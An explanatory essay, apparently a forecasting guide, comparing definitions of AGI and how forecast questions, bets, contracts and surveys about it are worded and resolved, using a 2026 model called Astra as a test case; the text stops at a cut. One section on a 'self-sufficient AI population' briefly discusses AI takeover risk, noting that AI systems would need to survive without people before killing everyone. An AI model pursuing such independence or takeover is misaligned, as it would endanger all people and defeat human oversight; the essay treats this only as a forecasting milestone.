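Burnell and colleagues say a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations. Few people would meet that standard themselves. If the ten faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) would be above the median in all of them. Mental abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but it must be well below half. The paper doesn't call this or any other profile AGI.

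The profiles it shows are hypothetical, and it doesn't contain results for a real system either. Good tests are missing for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to create some.

This approach could also lead to a different conclusion about memory from the one Hendrycks and colleagues reached. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they accept that a history test measures search ability once the system can use the internet. They propose giving people who take the test the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search tools and very long context windows as workarounds that hide a missing ability. Notes saved by a harness might therefore count as memory under Burnell and colleagues' framework but not under Hendrycks and colleagues'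 framework.

### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data, so a high score may reveal more about the training than about the system. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined intelligence by how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. In simplified form:

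efficiency = difficulty of the new skills ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can." Its ARC-AGI-3 games measure experience by counting actions, and the human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's preferred harness, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than a typical person, or about 48 actions for every 100 the person needed.

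Astra beat the human baseline on the resource that ARC Prize chose to count, but it looks far less efficient than a person when measured by cost. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra's best run cost $18,817 in total, which would be almost $19 a game even if there had been a thousand games. That price covers more than electricity, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is enormous. A forecaster who adopts this definition should say whether energy, money and training data also count toward efficiency.

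### Matching top experts

Some forecasters require a system that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a threshold of this kind. No single person meets it, since no one is a leading expert in surgery, tax law and number theory at once.

This standard is much higher than the 99th percentile in the DeepMind profiles. One adult in a hundred is a very good reasoner, but the best number theorists are perhaps one in a million. The standard is also harder to test, because most benchmarks use questions with known answers, while top experts spend much of their time on questions that nobody has answered. A fair test would have to give the system and the experts the same long projects and ask other experts to judge the results without knowing which were the system's. That would be slow and expensive even for a few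 fields, and the "virtually all" in this standard covers hundreds of them.

### Surviving without people

Planned Obsolescence proposes replacing AGI with a "self-sufficient AI population," meaning AI systems that, with their chips, robots and power supply, would survive if every human suddenly died. In that case, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely."

To do so, they would first have to repair the power stations and buildings that keep their chips running. To expand, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres, all using robots they could also maintain and replace. Over longer periods they would need new science, because the easiest sources of energy and materials would run out.

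This milestone depends on deployment as well as capability. Suppose an AI system could operate a power station but a company still employed people to do it. If those people died, the system might not get robots there in time. The post treats the dependence on deployment as an advantage, because its author expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work quickly once they can. Someone who doubts that disagrees with the author about the future, and a definition limited to capability would hide that disagreement.

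The milestone is also directly relevant to the risk that concerns the author, an AI takeover, because AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would soon shut down too. The author acknowledges that the milestone would still be hard to date exactly, because there would probably be a period when people did a few remaining jobs and nobody knew whether AI could replace them. In January 2026, the author thought that a self-sufficient population of AI systems might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

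### The choice of tasks

All of these definitions except the last depend on a set of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes this point mathematically. It defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, how often each kind comes up, how evaluators score performance, and the limits on resources such as time, memory and tools. Majumdar argues that a claim of AGI that leaves these out is undefined rather than false.

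In an invented example, a system succeeds at 95% of computer tasks and 10% of physical ones, and the pass mark for AGI is 80%.

| Share of computer tasks | Share of physical tasks | Average success | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 86.5% | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | No |

The system is the same in both rows. Only the mix of tasks has changed.

Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can reverse a judgment that a system is AGI. This is a serious problem for a system close to the pass mark, but less so for one well above it. Changing 1% of the tasks moves an average success rate by at most one percentage point, so the system in the first row would still pass. A forecaster can reduce the problem by choosing a pass mark that a system is unlikely to stay near for long.

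### The September 2026 claims

According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said at a news conference on 3 September that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time". He also said that it "might be about this model". International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports that he called the launch the beginning of the AGI era.

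Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors and that another 400,000 would come into operation. Nvidia benefits from enthusiasm about what its chips can produce. That doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence.

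Brockman shared Huang's post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). This is a weaker claim than saying that Astra is AGI, and no test of Astra could disprove it, because it also allows the last model or the next one to count. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials do not formally claim AGI. They describe Astra as the world's most intelligent and aligned model, which compares it with other models.

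Gary Marcus objected on the day of Huang's post. He wrote that "Huang gave no evidence and no definitions" and called the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat." He thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had published earlier. His point about the missing definition is stronger than his point about evidence. There was evidence about Astra, much of it impressive, but without a definition nobody could say whether it showed that Astra was AGI.

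When Astra beat ARC Prize's test, ARC Prize called the model a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It had taken the same position when it launched ARC-AGI-3, warning that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026), Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh says the test's games measure adaptive efficiency and leave out many other parts of human intelligence. He doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

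On 10 September the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra's published results with the tests for AGI that researchers had proposed. These tests range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to the coffee test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar kitchen and makes coffee. The society found that there was no generally accepted test for AGI, and that there were no direct results for Astra on many of the abilities people had proposed testing. For the imitation game, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

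### Applying the definitions to Astra

The verdicts below are inferences from published results, because nobody has put Astra through most of the tests that these definitions call for.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not tested | Results cover computer and office tasks, with no comparison across the economy |
| Scores 100% in the ten cognitive domains | Not tested | The published scores stop at GPT-5 |
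| "Emerging AGI" | Met | Much weaker chatbots met it in 2023 |
| "Competent AGI" | Not tested | It needs a comparison with skilled adults at most cognitive tasks |
| Above the human median in all ten faculties | Not tested | Good tests for several faculties are still missing |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as a person | Met in ARC-AGI-3's games, otherwise not tested | The games cover a narrow range of skills |
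| Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work | Probably not met | Large gaps remain on tests of computer work |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Not met | People still build and maintain the chips, power stations and robots |

The evidence most relevant to the charter's definition is about autonomy. Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, according to Business Standard. Its predecessor completed 65.7% and took 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow, Astra scored 41.4%. These results show that Astra can do a lot of office work alone but often fails. They can't establish whether it outperforms human workers without data on how often those workers would fail at the same tasks.

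The same 41.4% is the main reason for the "probably not met" against top experts, since a leading specialist in office automation would presumably get most of those workflows right. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, where it may already match the top experts. It still doesn't meet the definition, which requires breadth.

Astra has probably improved on GPT-5's score of 57% across the ten cognitive domains. For instance, its success in unfamiliar games suggests that it could now earn the missing point for adaptation. But a system that scores zero on memory storage can't exceed 90% overall. Astra might earn most of the points for memory storage if the evaluator counts saved notes as memory, and none if the model itself has to learn from experience.

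Aguilera Briones applied several kinds of definition to an earlier and more general claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based purely on task performance supported the claim. The evidence was from 2024 and 2025, and one person did all the scoring, so the result is an illustration rather than a measurement. But the pattern recurred with Astra in September 2026, when the people who said AGI had arrived pointed to performance and their critics asked about breadth, memory and autonomy.

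### Had human-level intelligence already arrived?

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, declared in a *Nature* commentary that AGI had been achieved. They argued that machines should be held to no higher standard than people, who count as generally intelligent without being perfect or mastering every subject.

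Salvaggio, Quattrociocchi and other critics objected to the commentary's reliance on test results. The philosopher Edward Feser objected instead that its notion of intelligence is too loose to support the conclusion, according to the blog post *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*. The post recommends his essay "No, AI does not have human-level intelligence", which appears to be an answer to the commentary.

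The commentary's standard is reasonable for the question it addresses, as a human case shows. Henry Molaison, an American patient, could no longer form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on an intelligence test, and nobody would say that he had stopped being generally intelligent. But he could not live independently or do most jobs, and he would have lost most of the points for memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

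A forecaster can therefore accept the commentary's conclusion without changing any forecast about employment. Even if language models are intelligent in the sense that Molaison was, the abilities they lack may keep them out of most occupations for years. Forecasters can predict which work machines will do without settling the dispute with Feser over what intelligence really is.

### Should forecasters drop the term?

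Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that researchers should stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of their field. They thought the term made people who wanted different things seem to share an aim, and that it hid choices about values behind a technical label. They recommended a larger number of more specific goals.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a related argument the same year in *AGI is not a milestone*. They contrasted AGI with nuclear weapons, whose first successful test was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. In their view, no level of AI capability will have such sudden effects, because the effects depend on how people adopt the technology. Businesses and governments would therefore not learn what to do from a company's announcement that it had built AGI.

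The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving responds to complaints that the term "AGI" is vague by arguing that a destination can be clear from far away even if it becomes ambiguous close up. A driver in Scotland can follow signs to London without knowing exactly where London begins. The boundary only becomes a problem in the suburbs, where passengers may disagree about whether they have arrived.

The choice of definition matters more as AGI gets closer. Suppose, for illustration, that systems will meet the various definitions of AGI at different times between 2025 and 2045. A forecaster in 1965 who knew this could have said that AGI was 60 to 80 years away, and the choice of definition would hardly have affected anyone's plans. A forecaster in 2026 would have to say that AGI is anywhere from already here to 19 years away, depending on the definition.

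Irving's reply is therefore a good defence of how people used the term in the past. In 2015 no system came close to meeting any of these definitions, and "AGI" was a convenient name for the whole range of capabilities they described. The term is still adequate for describing a company's general ambition, but Irving's reply does not justify leaving it undefined in a forecast made in late 2026, when Astra meets one definition, fails another and has not yet been tested against most of the rest.

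An OpenAI decision in September 2026 supported Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. The company limited access to Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities because the model had crossed the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework. That threshold concerns the ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems. The decision did not depend on whether Astra was AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several other milestones that could come before or after AGI, including AI that can carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI that can do all of AI research without human help.

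Their stronger claim, that no capability threshold will have sudden effects, is less certain. AI that could do all of AI research might speed up its own development, though how abruptly is an open question. A self-sufficient AI population would also be a qualitative change, because AI systems would no longer depend on people to keep running. These are reasons to forecast each event by name, but they don't show that "AGI", without a definition, is a useful name for either.

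Blili-Hamelin and colleagues address what researchers should aim for, not what forecasters should predict. Someone can think AGI is a bad goal and still want to know when it will arrive. The paper's warning about false consensus also applies to forecasting, because an average of ten experts' dates for "AGI" is not very informative if the experts have ten different systems in mind.

Which definition to use depends on what the forecast is for. Aguilera Briones distinguishes a definition that has to settle a public dispute from one that has to trigger protective measures, where false alarms are tolerable because acting late may be worse. A ministry worried about unemployment needs an economic definition with a fixed list of occupations. Someone studying the risk of AI takeover has more use for a definition based on self-sufficiency, but should also watch for dangerous abilities that would arrive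 well before it. A researcher who wants to know what current systems lack will learn more from a profile of separate abilities than from any yes-or-no definition. Forecasters who need the word "AGI" because their readers search for it can give a date for each of two definitions, one of them demanding, to show how far apart the dates are.

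## Writing a question that can be resolved

A definition of AGI describes what a system must be able to do. A forecast question based on it also needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. These rules specify the tests, the pass marks, the evidence that counts and who settles disputes.

The two most cited AGI questions are on Metaculus, a website that lets anyone submit a forecast and combines the forecasts into a community median. One is about "weakly general" AI and the other is about "general" AI.

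### The "weakly general AI" question

About 1,800 people have forecast an answer to Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). An older version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had the same aim but, by its own description, set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a related question about matching humans. By March 2023, Metaculus (2023) was using "weakly general AI system" instead of "Artificial General Intelligence system". An old article that says forecasters expect "AGI" by some date may therefore be about the easier question.

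The original wording lists four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do.

| Item | Requirement | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test hard enough to win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Disputed |
| Common sense | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas | Very probably |
| Mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT maths section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score met, training limit hard to check |
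| Video game | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No known demonstration |

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, claimed in February 2026 that only the video game item was still unmet. He said GPT-4.5 had met the conversation item, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT.

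That overstates GPT-3's performance. A Winograd schema is a sentence in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original set and about 78% on Winogrande, a larger and harder one. Later models are much better, but their developers have mostly stopped reporting results on this test.

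The conversation item is harder to settle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 blog post, describes finals in which four judges each took part in four rounds, with 25 minutes per round to question one program and one person. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post calls this item the hardest of the four because a judge who finds a weakness can keep pressing on it. GPT-4.5 passed a different test, in which people chatted for only five minutes.

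The Loebner Prize organisers dropped the judges from the original contest in 2019 and then discontinued the prize. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous."

Developers train models on huge collections of web pages and don't publish full lists of them, so outsiders can't count the SAT exams in the training data. *Montezuma's Revenge* is difficult because the player has to find keys and avoid traps for a long time before earning any points, so trial and error gives little guidance. GPT-6 Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it could work out the rules, but the ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based, and *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps.

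All four abilities must also belong to one "unified" system, not a set of specialised programs joined together. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the video game. A language model with a harness could qualify if the model itself plays the game, but probably not if the harness passes the game to a separate Atari program. Mollick's three passes came from three different models, so even if all were valid, they wouldn't show that one system had met three items.

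### The "general AI" question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is more demanding because its tasks only have to be possible for "at least some humans", and one of them is physical. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of the rules.

| Item | Requirement | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose the machine | No known demonstration |
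| Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions | No known demonstration |
| Knowledge | Average at least 90% on a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects | Yes, since 2024 |
| Programming | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a coding test called APPS, on the first try | Probably, though developers rarely report it |

To pass the robotics item, the system has to know how the parts fit together and also be able to pick up small pieces, align them and notice when one has slipped. It may use any suitable robot body, and one successful demonstration is enough. But under the unified-system rule, the system that controls the robot must also hold the two-hour conversation. A model that does every office job could still fail this question because the company that made it hasn't built a good robotic hand.

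Another Metaculus forecast suggests that the date for general AI depends more on the robotics item, or on the need for one system to do everything, than on conversation. In October 2025, the median in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, four years before the median for general AI at the time. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two questions.

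The criteria may also be too easy because a system could pass all four items and still be unable to acquire new skills. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a play-money market on Manifold, gave a 76% chance that the Metaculus question would resolve because of a system that the market's creator would not call AGI. Very few people traded in the market, so the percentage is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable.

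### Why the dates moved later, then earlier

| Date of forecast | Median for "weakly general" | Median for "general" |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median predicted date for weakly general AI moved later by 16 months, although models improved a great deal. Much of this shift could come from the passage of time rather than a loss of confidence in AI.

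In August 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance that the event would happen by 9 January 2026, a 50% chance by 19 April 2027 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before late July 2026. Suppose a forecaster learned nothing in the meantime except that the event had not happened. That 36% is gone, and half of the remaining 64% is 32%. The new median is the date at which the old forecast reached 68%:

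36% + (64% ÷ 2) = 68%, or about the middle of 2029

The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, almost a year earlier than that. So forecasters may well have thought the year's progress was faster than expected, even though their date moved later.

The criteria help explain why the question stayed open. Better scores in mathematics or programming can't resolve it while other items lack a convincing demonstration, and companies have little to gain from reviving a discontinued contest or training a flagship model on a 1984 video game. It is less clear which item matters most. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the video game and the unified-system rule. But Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which asks about learning the game in under half an hour, had a median of April 2026 in November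 2025, so its 62 forecasters evidently didn't expect the game to be an obstacle for long.

The criteria can't explain the change after July. By late October 2026, the median date had moved almost a year earlier for weakly general AI and almost two years earlier for general AI. Astra came out in between, and its results in unfamiliar games were directly relevant to one of the missing items. The dates may have moved again since. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi describes many forecasters revising their timelines in November after a report from METR, a group that measures AI capabilities.

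The October forecast for weakly general AI also put a 25% chance on dates up to 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters probably hadn't updated their predictions. But under the original rules, the question resolves to the date when the winning system's abilities were first made public, even if the judges rule on it later, so someone who thought Astra already met the criteria could sensibly predict a past date.

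### Waiting for a company's announcement

A question writer can avoid tests by asking whether a company will claim to have built AGI. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and the answer was no. In October 2025 its forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major laboratory would make such a claim that year. Prediction markets can use the same kind of rule. If a contract pays $1 when a company announces AGI by a deadline, a price of 10 cents implies a chance of about 10%.

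Questions that depend on a company announcing AGI are easy to resolve, but forecasters are then predicting what the company will say. The company could delay the announcement for years for legal reasons or bring it forward for marketing. Its employees may also know about the announcement before other traders do.

The wording still has to be precise about which statements count. After Greg Brockman's remarks at the launch of Astra, a question that counted any public statement by a senior executive would probably have resolved yes, but one that required an official company statement would have stayed open.

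Asking outsiders to judge doesn't always solve this problem. The Manifold market on "weak AGI" required agreement from "industry experts". One participant declined to bet on those terms, saying that people in the industry are biased.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so a great deal of money depended on whether it had. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

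OpenAI's charter defined AGI by economically valuable work, a definition too vague to settle a commercial dispute. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon.

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial test for AGI, which would be met only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as a condition on top of outperforming people at most commercially valuable work. At the time OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

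Accountants can measure profit once it is earned, but the reported test was about the ability to generate profit, so the companies could still have argued over a forecast of future sales. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence, because a very capable system can earn little if competitors sell something similar cheaply.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so the panel's decision mattered less than a ruling would have before.

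With the panel in place, OpenAI could no longer decide for itself whether its claim to have reached AGI was correct. However, the process began only when OpenAI declared AGI, and the announcement did not give the definition the panel would use. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

Two months later they signed new terms, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement never mentions AGI, so the end of the clause is an inference, though a strong one. Willison concludes that the clause has ended, and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also says the quoted phrase appears to refer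 to it.

OpenAI and Microsoft had strong reasons to find a workable test for AGI, but they eventually used calendar dates instead. As a result, Brockman's statement in September apparently had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

### Eight tasks out of ten

In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks at three levels:

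- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film; follow a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't a programmer.
- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

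Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the tasks. He put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. An ordinary gambler would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to accept those odds. But both men will donate their money whatever happens, and the winner's charity benefits, so the odds indicate Brundage's confidence less reliably than in a normal bet. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

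A system needs to manage only eight of the ten tasks, so failing any one of them can't block the result. If a system had an independent 80% chance of managing each task, it would have a 68% chance of managing at least eight but only an 11% chance of managing all ten. But the tasks vary greatly in difficulty. A system that can do the six easier ones still needs two of the four harder ones, so the bet could easily depend on whether the judges think a screenplay deserves an Oscar.

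The bet also lets its judges count a task that no system has attempted, if it is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. Under such a rule, a question that included *Montezuma's Revenge* would not stay unresolved just because companies had no interest in the game. But the judges would have to decide what a system could have done, which is harder than checking what it did.

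Ten completely separate systems would not count, although some tailoring to each task is allowed. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in robot hardware. After a mathematician raised concerns about the proof task, they narrowed it to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the system must succeed on all 20.

*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* uses criteria that require less judgment. One of its tasks is to unload a dishwasher and stack the dishes in a cabinet without breaking any, in less than 120% of the average human time. Anyone with a stopwatch can check that, whereas deciding whether something is "Nobel-calibre" takes an expert. But a robot could pass the dishwasher test without being intelligent in any broad sense.

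### "AGI 2027"

The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without giving a definition, test or judge. This is surprising because its publishers are unusually willing to check their own work. Lee reports that they graded their ten predictions from the previous year as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. They also said that a prediction with several conditions should be graded on all of them, rather than on the easiest.

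That rule doesn't help when a prediction states no conditions. If the publishers accept a company's own claim, they could mark "AGI 2027" correct as soon as an executive repeats what Brockman said in 2026. If they use Metaculus's general criteria, an AI system will also have to be able to assemble the model Ferrari. The deadline is unclear as well. The report comes out each October with predictions for the next 12 months, but "2027" could mean any time up to the end of December. The publishers can still fix this by choosing a definition before they see the results.

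### Signs of a bad question

A forecaster can often spot a weak question before spending time on it.

| Problem | Sign | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The test is obsolete | Nobody runs it or reports scores on it | Name someone who may choose an equivalent test |
| One item controls the date | A forecast for that item alone is about as late as the forecast for the whole question | Require most of the items, or forecast each one separately |
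| The judge has a stake | The person who rules on the claim gains or loses money by it | Appoint outsiders who can act without waiting for a declaration |
| A system meets the criteria without the ability they stood for | A narrow product could pass, or experts who see a pass don't change their minds | Use new tasks of many kinds |

Fixing one problem with a question can create another. New tasks make it harder for an AI system to pass a test by memorising answers, but somebody has to write them and pay for the test. A judge who is allowed to replace an obsolete test might choose an easier one.

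### Rewriting "AGI by 2030"

Suppose a forecaster says "AGI by 2030" and means a system that could replace most people who work at a computer. The statement could become this question:

"By 31 December 2030, will a single AI system successfully complete at least 80% of 200 computer-based work projects, at no more than the cost of hiring professionals to do them?"

The rest of the criteria might read as follows:

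- **System:** Developers may use any method and any general-purpose tools, but the same model and harness must do every project. Nobody may help after giving the instructions.
- **Tasks:** The judges draw the projects from 40 occupations on a list fixed in 2026. Each project would take an experienced professional between one and five days, and the system's developers can't see it in advance.
- **Success rate:** A project succeeds if two of three experienced reviewers would accept it from a paid professional. The reviewers also see work by people and don't know which is which. The system must succeed at least half the time in every occupation.
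- **Cost limit:** Computing and all other running costs may not exceed the professionals' fees.
- **Evidence:** The judges publish the projects, the results and the costs. If nobody has run the full test, they may rely on other published results, but only if they agree unanimously that the system would have passed.
- **Judge:** Three people whom the forecaster and a sceptic choose together in advance. None of them may work for an AI company or own shares in one.
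- **Deadline:** The system must exist by the end of 2030. The judges have until 30 June 2031 to rule, and without a ruling by then the answer is no.

Each choice leaves something out. Requiring a single system excludes a collection of specialised products that might replace just as many workers. The tasks don't include physical work or responsibilities that last for months, such as managing a team. A list of occupations from 2026 keeps the target fixed but omits new kinds of work that people take up later.

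An 80% success rate allows one failure in five, which would be unacceptable in a payroll department. The minimum for each occupation prevents a system from passing on programming and office paperwork alone, but it also means that one especially difficult occupation could determine the date. With five projects per occupation, a system would need three successes in each, so a good system could fail through a little bad luck. Chance also affects the overall score. A system whose true success rate is 80% would usually score between 74% and 86% on 200 projects, and would miss the pass mark almost half the time.

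The cost limit makes the question more useful to employers, but less so to anyone worried about dangerous abilities, since a system too expensive for office work could still be dangerous. Requiring published evidence means that a secret system inside a company doesn't count. The test would also be expensive. If commissioning a project from a professional cost $1,500 on average, the human work would come to $300,000, not including the reviewers' pay. Without a sponsor, the judges would probably have to rely on other results, and forecasters would then have to predict the judges' opinions as well as the progress of AI.

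A question with a single deadline at the end of 2030 resolves as "no" whether the system is finished in January 2031 or never. The forecaster can avoid this by keeping the other criteria the same and giving a probability for each of several years.

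## Estimating a date from surveys, panels and public statements

One way for a forecaster to estimate a date is to ask people who know the field. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute puts questions to a standing panel, and journalists interview the heads of AI companies. The latest dates from these sources run from 2028 to 2098, and much of that range comes from the wording of the questions.

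### Whom AI Impacts asks

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

The invitations go to people who have recently published at leading AI research venues. In 2022 these were two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports that researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to those from NeurIPS and ICML.

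Most people invited to these surveys don't reply. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. A low response rate can bias the results if researchers who expect AGI soon are more likely to answer than those who don't. In 2023, most of the groups that Grace and colleagues compared had replied at similar rates. That is somewhat reassuring, but nobody could compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who didn't.

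The mix of respondents affects the date. In the first three surveys, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected human-level machines significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. If these employees expect AGI as soon as their bosses do, the survey's date is too late for the field as a whole.

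### One event, two ways of asking

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines doing "every task better and more cheaply than human workers." AI Impacts asks respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption, to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption."

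AI Impacts asks a random half of respondents how many years it will be until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities version). It asks the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years version). The survey also asks some respondents about full automation of labor, which concerns occupations rather than tasks.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median of the raw answers to each version of the 2023 survey.

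| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked to name the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 2043, 20 years away. Those asked to name a probability gave a median of 30% for the same 20 years and 50% for 40 years. AI Impacts divided the respondents at random, so a difference this large must come from the form of the question. After processing the answers, Grace and colleagues put the date with a 50% chance 17 years away for one version of the question and 34 years away for the other.

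The surveys don't establish why this happens. One possible reason is that "How many years until a 50% chance?" implies that the chance will reach 50%. Someone who doubts that has to enter a huge number of years, but can answer 0% in the other version.

Changing only the form of the question therefore moves the date by about 17 years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing effects are usually 10 to 15 years. Two surveys may therefore differ by a decade even if their respondents agree about AI.

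### From three answers to one date

Grace and colleagues turn the answers into a single date in three steps:

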